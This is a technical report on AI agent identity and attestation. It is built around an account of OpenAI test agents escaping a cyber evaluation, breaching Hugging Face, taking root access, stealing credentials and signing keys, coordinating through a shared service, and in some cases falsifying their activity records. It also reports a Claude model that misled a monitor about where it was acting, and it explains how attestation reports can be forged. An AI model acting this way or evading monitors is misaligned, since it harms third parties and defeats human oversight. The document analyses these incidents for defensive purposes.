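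The agents were trying to cheat. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concludes from the agents' recorded reasoning that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

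### Dates and scale

Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. Schneier (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

| July 2026 (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
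| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet | OpenAI |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face could recover | Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production server first discloses internal data | OpenAI |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own command on a production server | OpenAI |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face could recover | Hugging Face, in Schneier |
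| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents' access | METR |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and reports that it has revoked and replaced the affected credentials | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | OpenAI |

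Hugging Face's replay of the incident contains 17,613 actions. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put 7,677 of them on 11 July. The total is a minimum, because Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs it retrieved from the third party's machine. Most of the actions led nowhere, according to the extracts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

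In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands in one production worker, a program that processes uploaded datasets, to having administrator access across several clusters. OpenAI reports that the agents eventually ran code on 41 such workers, gained root access on at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Schneier's summary, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test.

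### The models stayed at OpenAI

Neither company reports that an agent copied model weights. OpenAI's detailed list of what the agents took includes credentials, source code and test data but no weights, though OpenAI does not explicitly say that no weights left its systems. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from a store in OpenAI's cloud, and OpenAI later moved the saved versions of the main model into restricted storage and began rekeying them.

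The timing of the activity also suggests that the agents depended on OpenAI's servers. METR found that attack activity dropped significantly after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. Independent copies running elsewhere could have continued. The drop is fairly weak evidence, since the agents were also running out of useful leads.

The agents changed where they acted from by taking over a container that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. They used it as a relay and a base. Modal has confirmed that its own platform and isolation held.

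This can be a harder case for an identity scheme than stolen weights. Copied weights on a new host should at least fail a check, but here the model did not move to a new host. If Hugging Face had required a hardware report on the server running the model before accepting each request, the report would probably have been genuine, recent and correct throughout. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents altered the model or its servers during the attack. Hugging Face would have learned that an approved model was running on an approved machine, while the requests came from a rented container that presented other people's credentials.

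A company that uses deployment A could make the same mistake if it relied on evidence about its model provider's servers. It needs evidence about the machine that sends the request and a credential that works only from that machine.

Hugging Face could require every machine that joins its private internal network to have a key held in the hardware of a company machine, in addition to a credential. It cannot require this of every member of the public, because people log in from whatever computer they have. The agents used a stolen credential to enrol the Modal container in the private network, which gave them access to code repositories that the network's restrictions had protected. The container would probably have failed a check for a hardware key.

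The requests also did not make it obvious who was responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know which model the attacker had used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server. The companies made the connection by comparing their findings, a week after the attack had ended.

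### Which assumptions held

Neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's published conclusions mention workload attestation or hardware reports, so the evidence for some assumptions is indirect.

Attestation by a node agent assumes that the machine is uncompromised, and this assumption failed at both companies. Agents gained root on at least one Hugging Face production machine, on the virtual machine containing their own test environment and, on 19 July, on a machine in OpenAI's research cluster. A relying party could not have trusted a node agent on any of these machines. Neither company's account shows whether a trusted execution environment would have resisted the same agents.

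The accounts don't mention selectors, but the activity inside Hugging Face's dataset workers was close to a test of them. The agents' commands ran inside legitimate workers and could use the workers' own service account, so they would have matched the workers' registration entry, even one that included the image hash.

In another case, agents got OpenAI's package service to store their own image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it. Checking the image's hash would have exposed the substitution, which a check of the name alone would have missed.

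The assumption that most clearly failed was that only the recipient uses a credential. OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for the package service. The agents also used that service as an improvised message board to share what they found. On 10 July, one agent posted 14 Hugging Face user credentials there, and production credentials followed the next day. Agents in separate test runs then used them.

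Narrow permissions limited an agent's access in at least one case. With temporary credentials for a Hugging Face machine, the agent could read details of that machine and its workload, but the cluster denied its requests for wider access.

Hugging Face names long-lived credentials among the weaknesses that the agents exploited. Shorter lifetimes would have limited how long the agents could use credentials they had copied and passed around. They would have helped less inside the compromised workers, where the agents could have collected each replacement as it arrived. The agents also obtained signing keys at both companies and used them to make new tokens, and the expiry of old tokens would not have prevented that.

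Neither account includes an attestation report, so the incident did not directly test the assumption that such a report describes the machine making the request. A report about the model's server would have described a different machine from the one Hugging Face was dealing with.

The activity that Hugging Face attributed to one agent came from many instances. Its timeline describes "an autonomous AI agent" that rebuilt its tools whenever a short-lived environment started afresh, but METR counted roughly 700 agents in the attack, out of about 1,200 that used the main message board. Some of what looked to Hugging Face like one agent recovering was therefore probably another agent taking over using shared notes.

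OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, so these agents had not copied themselves. The experiments were supposed to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some agents chose names, such as PHASEONE10841, which helped METR follow who had assigned work to whom. But a name that an agent writes in its own message doesn't prove which instance sent it. To trace one agent among hundreds, an operator has to assign the identifier itself and record it somewhere the agent cannot alter. Protecting the record matters because METR found small-scale falsification in some agents' activity records.

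The assumption that measured software determines behaviour also failed. Many agents began by working on their own tasks and joined the attack after reading other agents' messages. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Reading the messages did not change their weights, so a hash of the weights would have been the same before and after.

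In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the harness and system prompt from its public products could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Attestation that also measured the harness and system prompt, as Omega does, would have captured that difference, but not the messages on the board.

Stopping the workload ended only part of its authority, because some of what the agents had stolen remained usable after their runs ended. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents based on a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used it to make themselves administrators again.

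The clean-up shows how much an agent can leave behind after its process ends. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts and six pods that agents had created, and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that all workloads using the main model's family had shut down. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

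### How far the incident generalises

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. It also faced tasks that may have had no legitimate solution. The incident therefore cannot show how often a released agent would break out while doing ordinary work.

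The incident does not provide a success rate for the prototype. The 700 agents shared methods and persuaded one another to join, so their actions were closer to one large event than to 700 independent trials. The incident also cannot show whether the agents could have copied their own weights, since neither company describes an attempt. METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the compromise, so the public evidence on those points comes mainly from the companies involved.

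Incidents involving Anthropic's models make it hard to treat this one as a single company's accident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests without cyber safeguards. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not have to break out, because a misconfiguration had given them internet access, and Anthropic found no coordination between instances. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions another case, from the UK AI Security Institute's testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had intentionally given it access.

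### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had already tried to contain the problem once. On 5 July, it took the package service offline after agents had taken control of it. That day and the next, it removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaws it knew about. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next morning. OpenAI based its later changes on the assumption that any single barrier may fail.

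OpenAI is limiting outbound connections from its research clusters to a small set of approved destinations. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a controlled cache that some tasks need. Separate controls are meant to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network limits. OpenAI has also removed the package service from the environment where the agents ran.

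High-risk code now has to run inside a virtual machine that restricts its access to the host. Two independent layers, one around the virtual machine and one around the cluster, limit the code's network connections. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that these workloads can still reach, because the July escape went through one of those services.

These changes mainly limit what an agent can reach, and the plan does not include a separate identity for each agent. That is a reasonable priority for a test environment, where agents need few outside services. In deployment A, the agent must reach the repository and the build system, so the company needs both network limits and credentials that distinguish one agent from another.

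OpenAI is adding tripwires, sensors on its machines, and common monitoring of identities and networks. Automated monitors read the models' reasoning and actions and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event. OpenAI says the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

An alert might not have stopped the agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board and a way into the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Under the new procedure, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, a rule that may matter as much as better detection.

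Monitoring a model's reasoning can also miss serious behaviour, as Anthropic found when it tested its monitors on its own incidents. The monitors that reviewed reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor accepted that description. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. An operator should therefore check an agent's account of where it is acting against network records that the agent cannot write to.

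## What hardware-backed evidence proves, and when it fails

A node agent's checks can't be trusted once an intruder has root on the machine, as AI agents did at both companies in July. Processor makers designed trusted execution environments for this situation. In these, the processor isolates a workload from the rest of the machine and signs a statement about the software it loaded, so the statement should stay reliable even if the host's operating system is compromised.

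Deployment B depends on such statements. Its operator needs to know what a valid one establishes and who could produce a false one.

### From launch to a released key

Suppose the operator rents a server whose AMD processor supports SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. (Intel's equivalent is TDX, and Intel's older SGX protects part of one program instead of a whole virtual machine.) On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, can read and change everything in their memory. SEV-SNP is meant to prevent both. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page. According to *Mior* (2026), a study of a flaw in SEV-SNP, the encryption keeps the contents secret and the table protects them from being changed.

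Before the virtual machine starts, a small security processor inside the chip measures the machine's initial contents. This launch measurement covers only what is in memory at that moment. The operating system, the harness and the weights usually load later, so software covered by the launch measurement has to measure them.

A running virtual machine can request a report. The security processor fills in the launch measurement and its own firmware version, adds a short piece of data supplied by the virtual machine, and signs the result with a key specific to that chip. The supplied data ties the report to the current exchange and typically contains the relying party's nonce and the hash of a public key that the virtual machine has just created.

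The operator's key service then checks the report. AMD's certificate authenticates the chip's key, and further certificates link it to a root key that the service stored in advance. The service compares the measurement with the value it expects and can reject firmware that is too old. If the checks pass, it encrypts the secret so that only the virtual machine with the right private key can read it. The secret might unlock a customer database, or the model's weights if the operator has trained the model further.

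The secret arrives only after the check, so the disk image does not have to contain it, and a host that starts an altered image gets a virtual machine without the secret.

### Extending the check to a GPU

Encrypting the CPU's memory does little to protect a model that runs on a GPU, which has its own memory. In a standard confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor can still reach the GPU's memory. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, the paper on Omega, lists model weights among the data at risk.

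Some newer GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, have a confidential mode. The GPU produces its own signed report on its identity, firmware and support for that mode. The virtual machine checks this report and sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU, which then rejects requests from outside the channel.

The relying party needs to know that the processor's report and the GPU's report describe the same computer. Omega links them by putting a hash of the GPU's report into the data that the virtual machine supplies for the processor's report. This link is only as reliable as the processor's report, because the software inside the virtual machine chooses which GPU report to include. If the processor's report is false, a genuine report from somebody else's GPU can accompany it.

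Confidential mode seems to slow a model only slightly under a light load. In Omega's tests with an eight-billion-parameter model and one request a second, throughput with and without it differed by less than 3%. The wait for the first token rose from about 23 to about 31 milliseconds.

### What a valid report establishes

A valid report supports only the conclusion that a genuine processor of a known type, with a certain firmware version, started an environment whose initial contents have a certain hash. If the report includes a public key, software in that environment supplied it. Even these conclusions assume that nobody has extracted the chip's key and that the processor has no flaw that lets the host interfere.

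The hash is useful only if the relying party knows what software it stands for. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 overview by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes how this works on two large clouds. Google publishes the startup firmware for its confidential virtual machines as a compiled program, without the source code. A customer can confirm that the firmware is the one Google intended, but would have to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does. On Microsoft's Azure, the hardware measures a layer of Microsoft's software, and that layer handles the measurements of the customer's system. In both cases, the customer relies partly on the cloud company's word about what the measured software is or does.

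A report does not cover what the software does after the hardware measures it. Suppose the agent in deployment B reads an invoice that contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The instruction arrives as data, after the measurement. If the agent obeys, reports from a minute before and a minute after will contain the same measurements, and both will be correct.

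Hardware-backed evidence does not identify who is using the software or who benefits from it. If somebody obtains the operator's disk image and starts it on another server of the same type, the measurements will match. A key service that checks nothing else will release the operator's secrets to that copy. The approved software might still keep them from its new user, but that user controls what it reads and when it runs. The key service should also require something only the operator can supply, such as a signature approving that particular launch.

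The report also omits location. Researchers led by Sardar exploited this gap to divert connections from a genuine machine to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

A trusted execution environment does not confine the agent running inside it. It protects its contents from the host, but the agent can still open network connections like any other program. Supervision may also become harder, because the host's security tools can no longer inspect the agent's memory. The operator has to monitor the agent from a protected place inside the virtual machine or watch its network traffic.

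### Omega

A hardware report normally describes a whole virtual machine, so separate evidence for each agent requires giving each its own virtual machine. This slows startup and limits how many agents a server can run. In the tests for *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, a confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's processors support only about 500 of them on one server. The paper's system, Omega, instead puts several agents into a single confidential virtual machine and separates them inside it.

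The design uses three of the privilege levels that AMD's processors enforce. A small monitor runs at the highest level. Below it, one layer handles storage, the GPU and the network, and an orchestrator starts the agents and passes messages between them. The agents run at the lowest level, each in its own compartment. The model has a separate compartment, so an agent can send it requests but cannot read its weights. Agents have no direct access to the network, so every call to an outside tool must pass through the orchestrator.

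Omega measures the software in layers as well. The hardware measures the monitor, and the startup software measures each further layer as it loads. When an application first runs, Omega measures the application's code, model, any add-on weights and policy. For each task, it measures only the user's input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these with the earlier measurements. In the tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds, the agent 1.6 seconds, and the input and output about 0.2 seconds. Attestation would therefore take about 26 seconds for a first request and a fraction of a second for later ones.

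These measurements cannot show whether an agent will obey an instruction it reads, so the orchestrator also checks each action against the policy. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to buy a guitar, and a hidden instruction tells it to buy guitars only in pairs. If the policy allows only one purchase, the orchestrator blocks the second. The agent cannot change the policy, because the orchestrator keeps and enforces it outside the agent's compartment.

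This works well for actions that somebody can describe in advance, such as buying one item or contacting a listed address. It would help less with a coding agent, because the agent's main tool runs whatever command the model writes, and a rule broad enough to allow useful commands will probably allow some harmful ones.

On a set of web tasks, each turn (one round of the agent consulting its model and acting) took 5% to 20% less time than with a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent. On average, a turn took 7% longer than with unprotected virtual machines and 36% longer than with unprotected containers. These figures exclude the time spent calculating measurements. Starting an agent took about a tenth of a second.

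The prototype lacked the hardware privilege levels that are supposed to keep agents away from the orchestrator and the monitor. The researchers estimated, from the cost of switching between levels, that adding them would slow a task by at most 0.03%. That seems plausible, but the tests do not show whether the inner isolation would withstand an agent that tried to break it. Until this is tested, operators should not rely on the inner isolation to separate agents with different permissions.

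The attestation protocol has better support, because the researchers used an automated tool to prove that if a user's checks succeed, a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof assumes that the processor and GPU reports are sound, and the threat model for the whole design excludes physical attacks.

### TRACE

Omega's evidence is in its own format, so any other service would need special software to check it. TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is an attempt at a common format. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over governance of TRACE. The Coalition for Secure AI hosts the technical work.

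A TRACE record is a single signed document about one agent. The first version of the specification, *TRACE v0.1*, supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100. The table lists the main contents of its sample record.

| Part of the record | What a checker can learn | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE ID | The agent's workload name | Which of several instances used the name |
| Model name, version and hash of the weights | Which model the record refers to | Whether a hosted model's provider really ran that file |
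| Hardware type and measurement | What software the environment loaded | How the agent behaved afterwards |
| Hash of the policy, and whether the system enforced it | Which rules applied | Whether the rules were strict enough |
| Hash of the tool transcript, and the number of calls | Whether anyone has altered the transcript since | What the calls caused on other machines |

The record also gives the class of data involved, the origin of the software and the result from the service that checked the hardware evidence. Anyone can verify the record without contacting the issuer.

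The sample record contains a hash of a Claude model's weights. In deployment A, the company calls Claude over the network and does not have the weights, so it cannot calculate the hash and would have to accept it from whoever hosts the model. In deployment B, software inside the virtual machine can calculate the hash from the weights file.

OPAQUE cites the July incident as an argument for TRACE. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, quotes the company as saying that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls remained in force. That is a fair reading of the incident. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, goes further and expects that widespread use of TRACE would let companies limit what agents may do and prove afterwards what they did.

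The second half of that promise is too strong. TRACE's reference software enforces policy where an agent calls a tool. A transcript might show that an agent ran a command, but not everything the command did. The agents in July escaped through a flaw in a shared service they were allowed to use. Such a record would still have helped the investigators.

TRACE is also very new, and version 0.1 is a developer preview that may change in incompatible ways. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download such packages repeatedly, so the figure does not show how many organisations use TRACE. Support from AMD and Intel probably matters more, because every record depends on their hardware.

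### What the physical attacks broke

In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat these protections. Their three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, all used an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and its memory. A fourth attack, DDRop, followed in September 2026. In the table, DDR5 is a newer generation of server memory than DDR4.

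| Attack | Products | Result | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 | Extracted a signing key and forged SGX reports | Physical access, equipment under $1,000, under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX on the same generation | Defeated SGX's protection | Physical access and an interposer |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, all with DDR5 | Forged Intel reports and extracted a private key from an AMD virtual machine | Physical access, equipment under $1,000, about 15 minutes |
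| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Interfered with protected virtual machines and forged TDX reports | Control of the server and a low-cost device that takes minutes to install |

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the Xeon generations. The times for WireTap and TEE.fail come from the Ritual engineer's overview.

TEE.fail changed the discussion because the attack was cheap and worked on current products. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes building the equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at around $170,000. The Intel machines they attacked had the status "UpToDate", meaning that they had passed Intel's own checks as fully patched and trustworthy.

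On Intel hardware, the researchers extracted a key from the chain that authenticates attestation reports, so they could forge them. On AMD hardware, they extracted a key belonging to a program inside a confidential virtual machine. That key would not let them forge AMD's reports, but extracting it could be just as damaging to an operator whose agent keeps its credentials in such a machine.

The attack affected NVIDIA's GPUs indirectly. SecurityWeek quotes Chuang and colleagues as explaining that NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on confidential virtual machines as its trust anchor. After subverting the processor's report, they presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran work on an unprotected GPU.

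Earlier attack devices for DDR5 memory were bulky and slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports a compact device that runs at full speed. The attack works because the memory encryption on these servers keeps data secret but does not guarantee that the data is current. The attacker needs both the device and control of the server (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

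### Why an extracted key lets false reports pass

A verifier checks that a certified key signed the message it receives, without inspecting the processor itself. The signature is good evidence as long as the key stays inside hardware that signs only true measurements.

Somebody who has extracted the key from a chip can sign a message containing any measurements they like, including the values the verifier expects, which operators often publish so that others can check them. The certificates still lead to Intel, because Intel did certify that chip. A fresh nonce doesn't help, because whoever has the key can sign that too.

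According to Chuang and colleagues, a key leaked from one machine can sign forged reports on any processor. A relying party that accepts every genuine Intel server is therefore only as safe as the most poorly guarded one, which may belong to an unknown party.

WireTap demonstrates the consequence on the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep data confidential. The attack used a forged report to join the network and obtain its consensus seed, a secret meant only for protected machines. The key service in deployment B would be vulnerable to the same attack if it relied on the report alone.

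Verifiers can stop accepting a leaked key once the maker knows about the leak, but a well-made forgery does not reveal it. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility or, more strictly, accepting only specific processors that the relying party knows are in safe places. Verifiers would then reject a key from a stranger's server.

### What Intel and AMD promise

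Intel and AMD both responded that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. Intel added in its notice on TEE.fail that the research does not change its earlier position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which appears to concern Battering RAM.

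The makers could not easily fix the problem on existing servers. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that programs can take some precautions, but that these would probably be expensive. It also reported that nobody had found the attack in use outside research.

AMD has occasionally released fixes for attacks it doesn't promise to stop. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that requires physical access. AMD considered the flaw out of scope but released fixes in December 2025 as an additional layer of defence. An operator can't count on AMD to do the same for every future attack.

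The makers have a reasonable case. Most confidential virtual machines run in large data centres, and the Ritual engineer's overview describes Google's as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. Attaching a device to a server there and retrieving the results would involve several people and leave traces. The overview also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google. She thinks it is a mistake to try to eliminate all trust in the host, and that the technology's main value is in making it too difficult to compel a cloud company to hand over customers' data.

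The position is less convincing when the purpose is to avoid trusting the machine's owner. Chuang and colleagues point out that some blockchain networks let anybody join from anywhere with a valid report. Every participant in such a network normally has physical access to their own machine. A service has the same weakness if it releases keys to an AI agent with a valid report regardless of where the agent is running.

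### Attacks that need only control of the host

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a flaw in AMD's processors that attackers could exploit without physical access to the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a malicious cloud host could use it to read and change the memory of confidential virtual machines and to forge attestation reports.

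AMD treats this kind of flaw as in scope and fixes it. For EPYC 9005 server processors, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists new firmware dated November 2025, months before the public disclosure. It gives the minimum security version that a fixed machine should report, so a verifier can reject machines that report an older version. AMD derives the signing key partly from the firmware version, which should prevent a machine with old firmware from signing as if it had the new firmware.

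The fix did not prevent another software-only attack on the same internal routing, which *Mior* described in September 2026. This attack again let a malicious hypervisor read and modify protected memory and forge valid reports. *SKYFALL*, also from 2026, describes a different flaw that lets privileged host software extract data from confidential virtual machines.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that AMD dated its first fixes for both flaws 12 August. It planned to send server makers the complete platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Customers then have to get the update from their server's maker, so some servers will probably remain exposed into 2027. The operator of deployment B should ask its cloud provider which version it runs, and should set the minimum version in its own verifier rather than rely on the provider's answer.

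### Who has the necessary access

An agent that acts only over a network cannot carry out physical attacks, such as attaching a device to a memory slot, without a person's help, however good it is at finding software flaws. Inside an attested virtual machine, it can still request genuine reports and use any keys the virtual machine has received.

Whoever owns the machine that the agent moves to may well have that access. If a copy of deployment B's agent ends up on a server in a stranger's office, the server would normally fail the operator's check because it does not run the approved software in a protected environment. But if the owner has extracted a key from any suitable Intel machine, the server can present a report with all the expected measurements, and the key service may release the database key. The owner could be anyone who controls the hardware and wants the check to succeed,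 such as a criminal who stole the agent, a small hosting company or an employee acting alone.

An agent may be able to take control of a host, as the July incident showed. An agent that controlled the hypervisor on an unpatched AMD server would have the access that Fabricked and Mior require. It would first have to gain that control, either from outside the host or by breaking out of its own virtual machine, but it would not need anyone on site.

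Extracting a key requires physical access, but the extracted key is data that can be sold or left in a file. An agent could then find and use it, like the other credentials that agents collected in July. There is no public evidence that anyone has sold such a key. Still, defenders should not assume that everyone using a forged report has physical access, because only the person who extracted the key needed it.

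### Deployments A and B

For deployment A, hardware evidence is a useful addition but cannot prove which agent is acting. A report on the model provider's servers would describe the wrong machine, as it would have in July. A report on the cluster would show what software the harness's machine loaded, but nothing about the commands the model chooses.

The company would gain more by using a trusted execution environment for a small, stable program that holds secrets, most obviously the proxy that keeps the agent's credentials. If the proxy runs inside its own confidential virtual machine and the firmware is current, its keys should stay secret even if the agent takes over the host. The agent could still ask the proxy to sign requests, so the proxy needs rules about which requests it accepts.

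For deployment B, a valid report is good evidence that approved software started on genuine hardware. It should stop a copy on an ordinary server from obtaining keys and a modified harness from passing as the original. This protection is fairly strong on a patched host against an agent that acts only over the network, but it is weak against the machine's owner. No update will fix that weakness on current Intel servers.

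The operator can avoid much of that weakness by choosing which machines to accept. The key service should keep a list of specific processors in data centres whose physical security the operator trusts, and refuse all others, even if their reports are perfect. It should also require the GPU's report to be tied to the processor's, and require the operator to approve each launch separately. Somebody will have to update the list if the virtual machine moves to new hardware. This is inconvenient for a service that needs to scale quickly, but it prevents a relocated agent from getting new keys until the operator has approved its new machine.

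None of this restricts what the approved agent does with the keys. For that, deployment B needs controls like Omega's, where a separate program checks each action.

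## Proving there is only one instance, and where it runs

A valid hardware report shows the operator of deployment B that approved software started on a genuine processor. To tie authority to one known agent, the operator also needs to know that no second instance is running and that the first is where it should be. A measurement can't establish either, because two servers started from the same disk image report the same hash, even if only one of them is in the operator's data centre.

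Each processor signs with its own key, so a service that received both reports could detect that they came from different processors. Without a list of known processors, it could not identify the one the operator had chosen. If both virtual machines ran on the same processor, even the signing key would be the same.

### Cloning and rollback

Someone who controls the host can give a protected program two conflicting histories. They can clone it by starting two live instances from the same state, or roll it back by stopping it and restarting it from an old saved state.

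Suppose an agent may spend $1,000 a day and keeps its running total on disk. By the afternoon it has spent $900, and then somebody restores that morning's copy of the disk. This resets the total to zero, so the agent can spend another $1,000. If somebody instead clones the agent at the start of the day, both instances start with a total of zero and spend $1,000 each. In both cases, every instance follows its rules and can produce a valid report.

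Most research on cloning concerns enclaves, Intel's name for the protected environments that SGX creates. *No Forking Way* (2023) examined 72 applications that use SGX and found that about a fifth were open to cloning. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) give the full analysis in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*. They worked mainly from each project's published design, so their count of 14 vulnerable applications reflects design flaws, not successful break-ins.

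SGX prevents some copying. Nobody can copy the memory of a running enclave into another one, and the key that encrypts an enclave's saved data depends on the processor, so another machine cannot read that data. But whoever controls the operating system can start as many enclaves from the same program as the machine has room for, and they all get the same storage key. If one of them saves a secret to disk, the others can read it. According to Briongos and colleagues, Intel acknowledges that it has no way to tell such enclaves apart.

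Three of the 14 vulnerable applications already used a monotonic counter, a number that can only go up, to protect against rollback. The program saves the counter's current value with its data and checks the saved value against the counter when it restarts, so it can detect old data. But a clone that starts from the newest data passes this check.

Seven others saved nothing to disk, so they had nothing to roll back, but an attacker could still send some customers to one instance and the rest to another. Customers on one instance would then never see changes made by customers on the other. Similarly, if an operator told one instance of an agent to stop, a second instance that never received the message would carry on.

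### Admitting only one instance

Hardware counters would be the simplest defence against rollback, but they are slow and scarce. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that SGX's counters take 60 to 250 milliseconds per update and can wear out within days. Confidential virtual machines, which deployment B uses, have no such counters. One SGX application studied by Briongos and colleagues did block clones with counters, but it reserved every counter on the machine when it started, leaving none for other programs.

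Briongos and colleagues also built CloneBuster, a detector that needs no outside help. Instances of the same program repeatedly fill the same part of the processor's cache (its small, fast memory) and time how long their data takes to load. A second instance pushes out the first one's data, which makes loading measurably slower. In tests, CloneBuster scored up to 0.99 on a scale that combines missed clones and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But it only detects clones that share a processor, and an agent's operator has at least as much reason to worry about a copy on another server.

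The more general defence is a register outside the machine that keeps the counters and admits one instance at a time. ROTE, a 2017 design, spreads the counters over several machines. Briongos and colleagues warn that such a design may itself need protection against cloning during setup, and in ROTE's case that means a trusted administrator.

CVM-Store, from October 2026, applies the idea to confidential virtual machines. Before launch, a trusted party, normally the machine's user, registers the instance with a counter service. The virtual machine creates a key pair every time it starts, and the private key never leaves it. After checking the hardware report, the trusted party encrypts the disk key with the public key, as deployment B's key service does with its secrets. From then on, the virtual machine writes increasing counter values into its data and regularly sends the latest one to the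 counter service.

| Event | What happens in CVM-Store |
|---|---|
| The virtual machine crashes or restarts | Its key pair is gone, so the trusted party has to check it and send the disk key again |
| Somebody restores an old copy of the disk | Its counter value is behind the service's, and the virtual machine rejects the data |
| Somebody starts a second virtual machine from the same image | It has a different key pair and cannot decrypt the disk key |
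| The operator moves the workload | The old instance shuts down, the trusted party replaces it in the register, and only then does the new one receive the disk key |

The hardware's report does not by itself rule out a second instance. It shows that a particular key pair belongs to a virtual machine with the right software, but the second virtual machine in the table could produce an equally good report about its own key pair. That machine stays locked out only because the trusted party does not send it the disk key. A key service that automatically sent the disk key in response to every valid report would send it to the clone as well.

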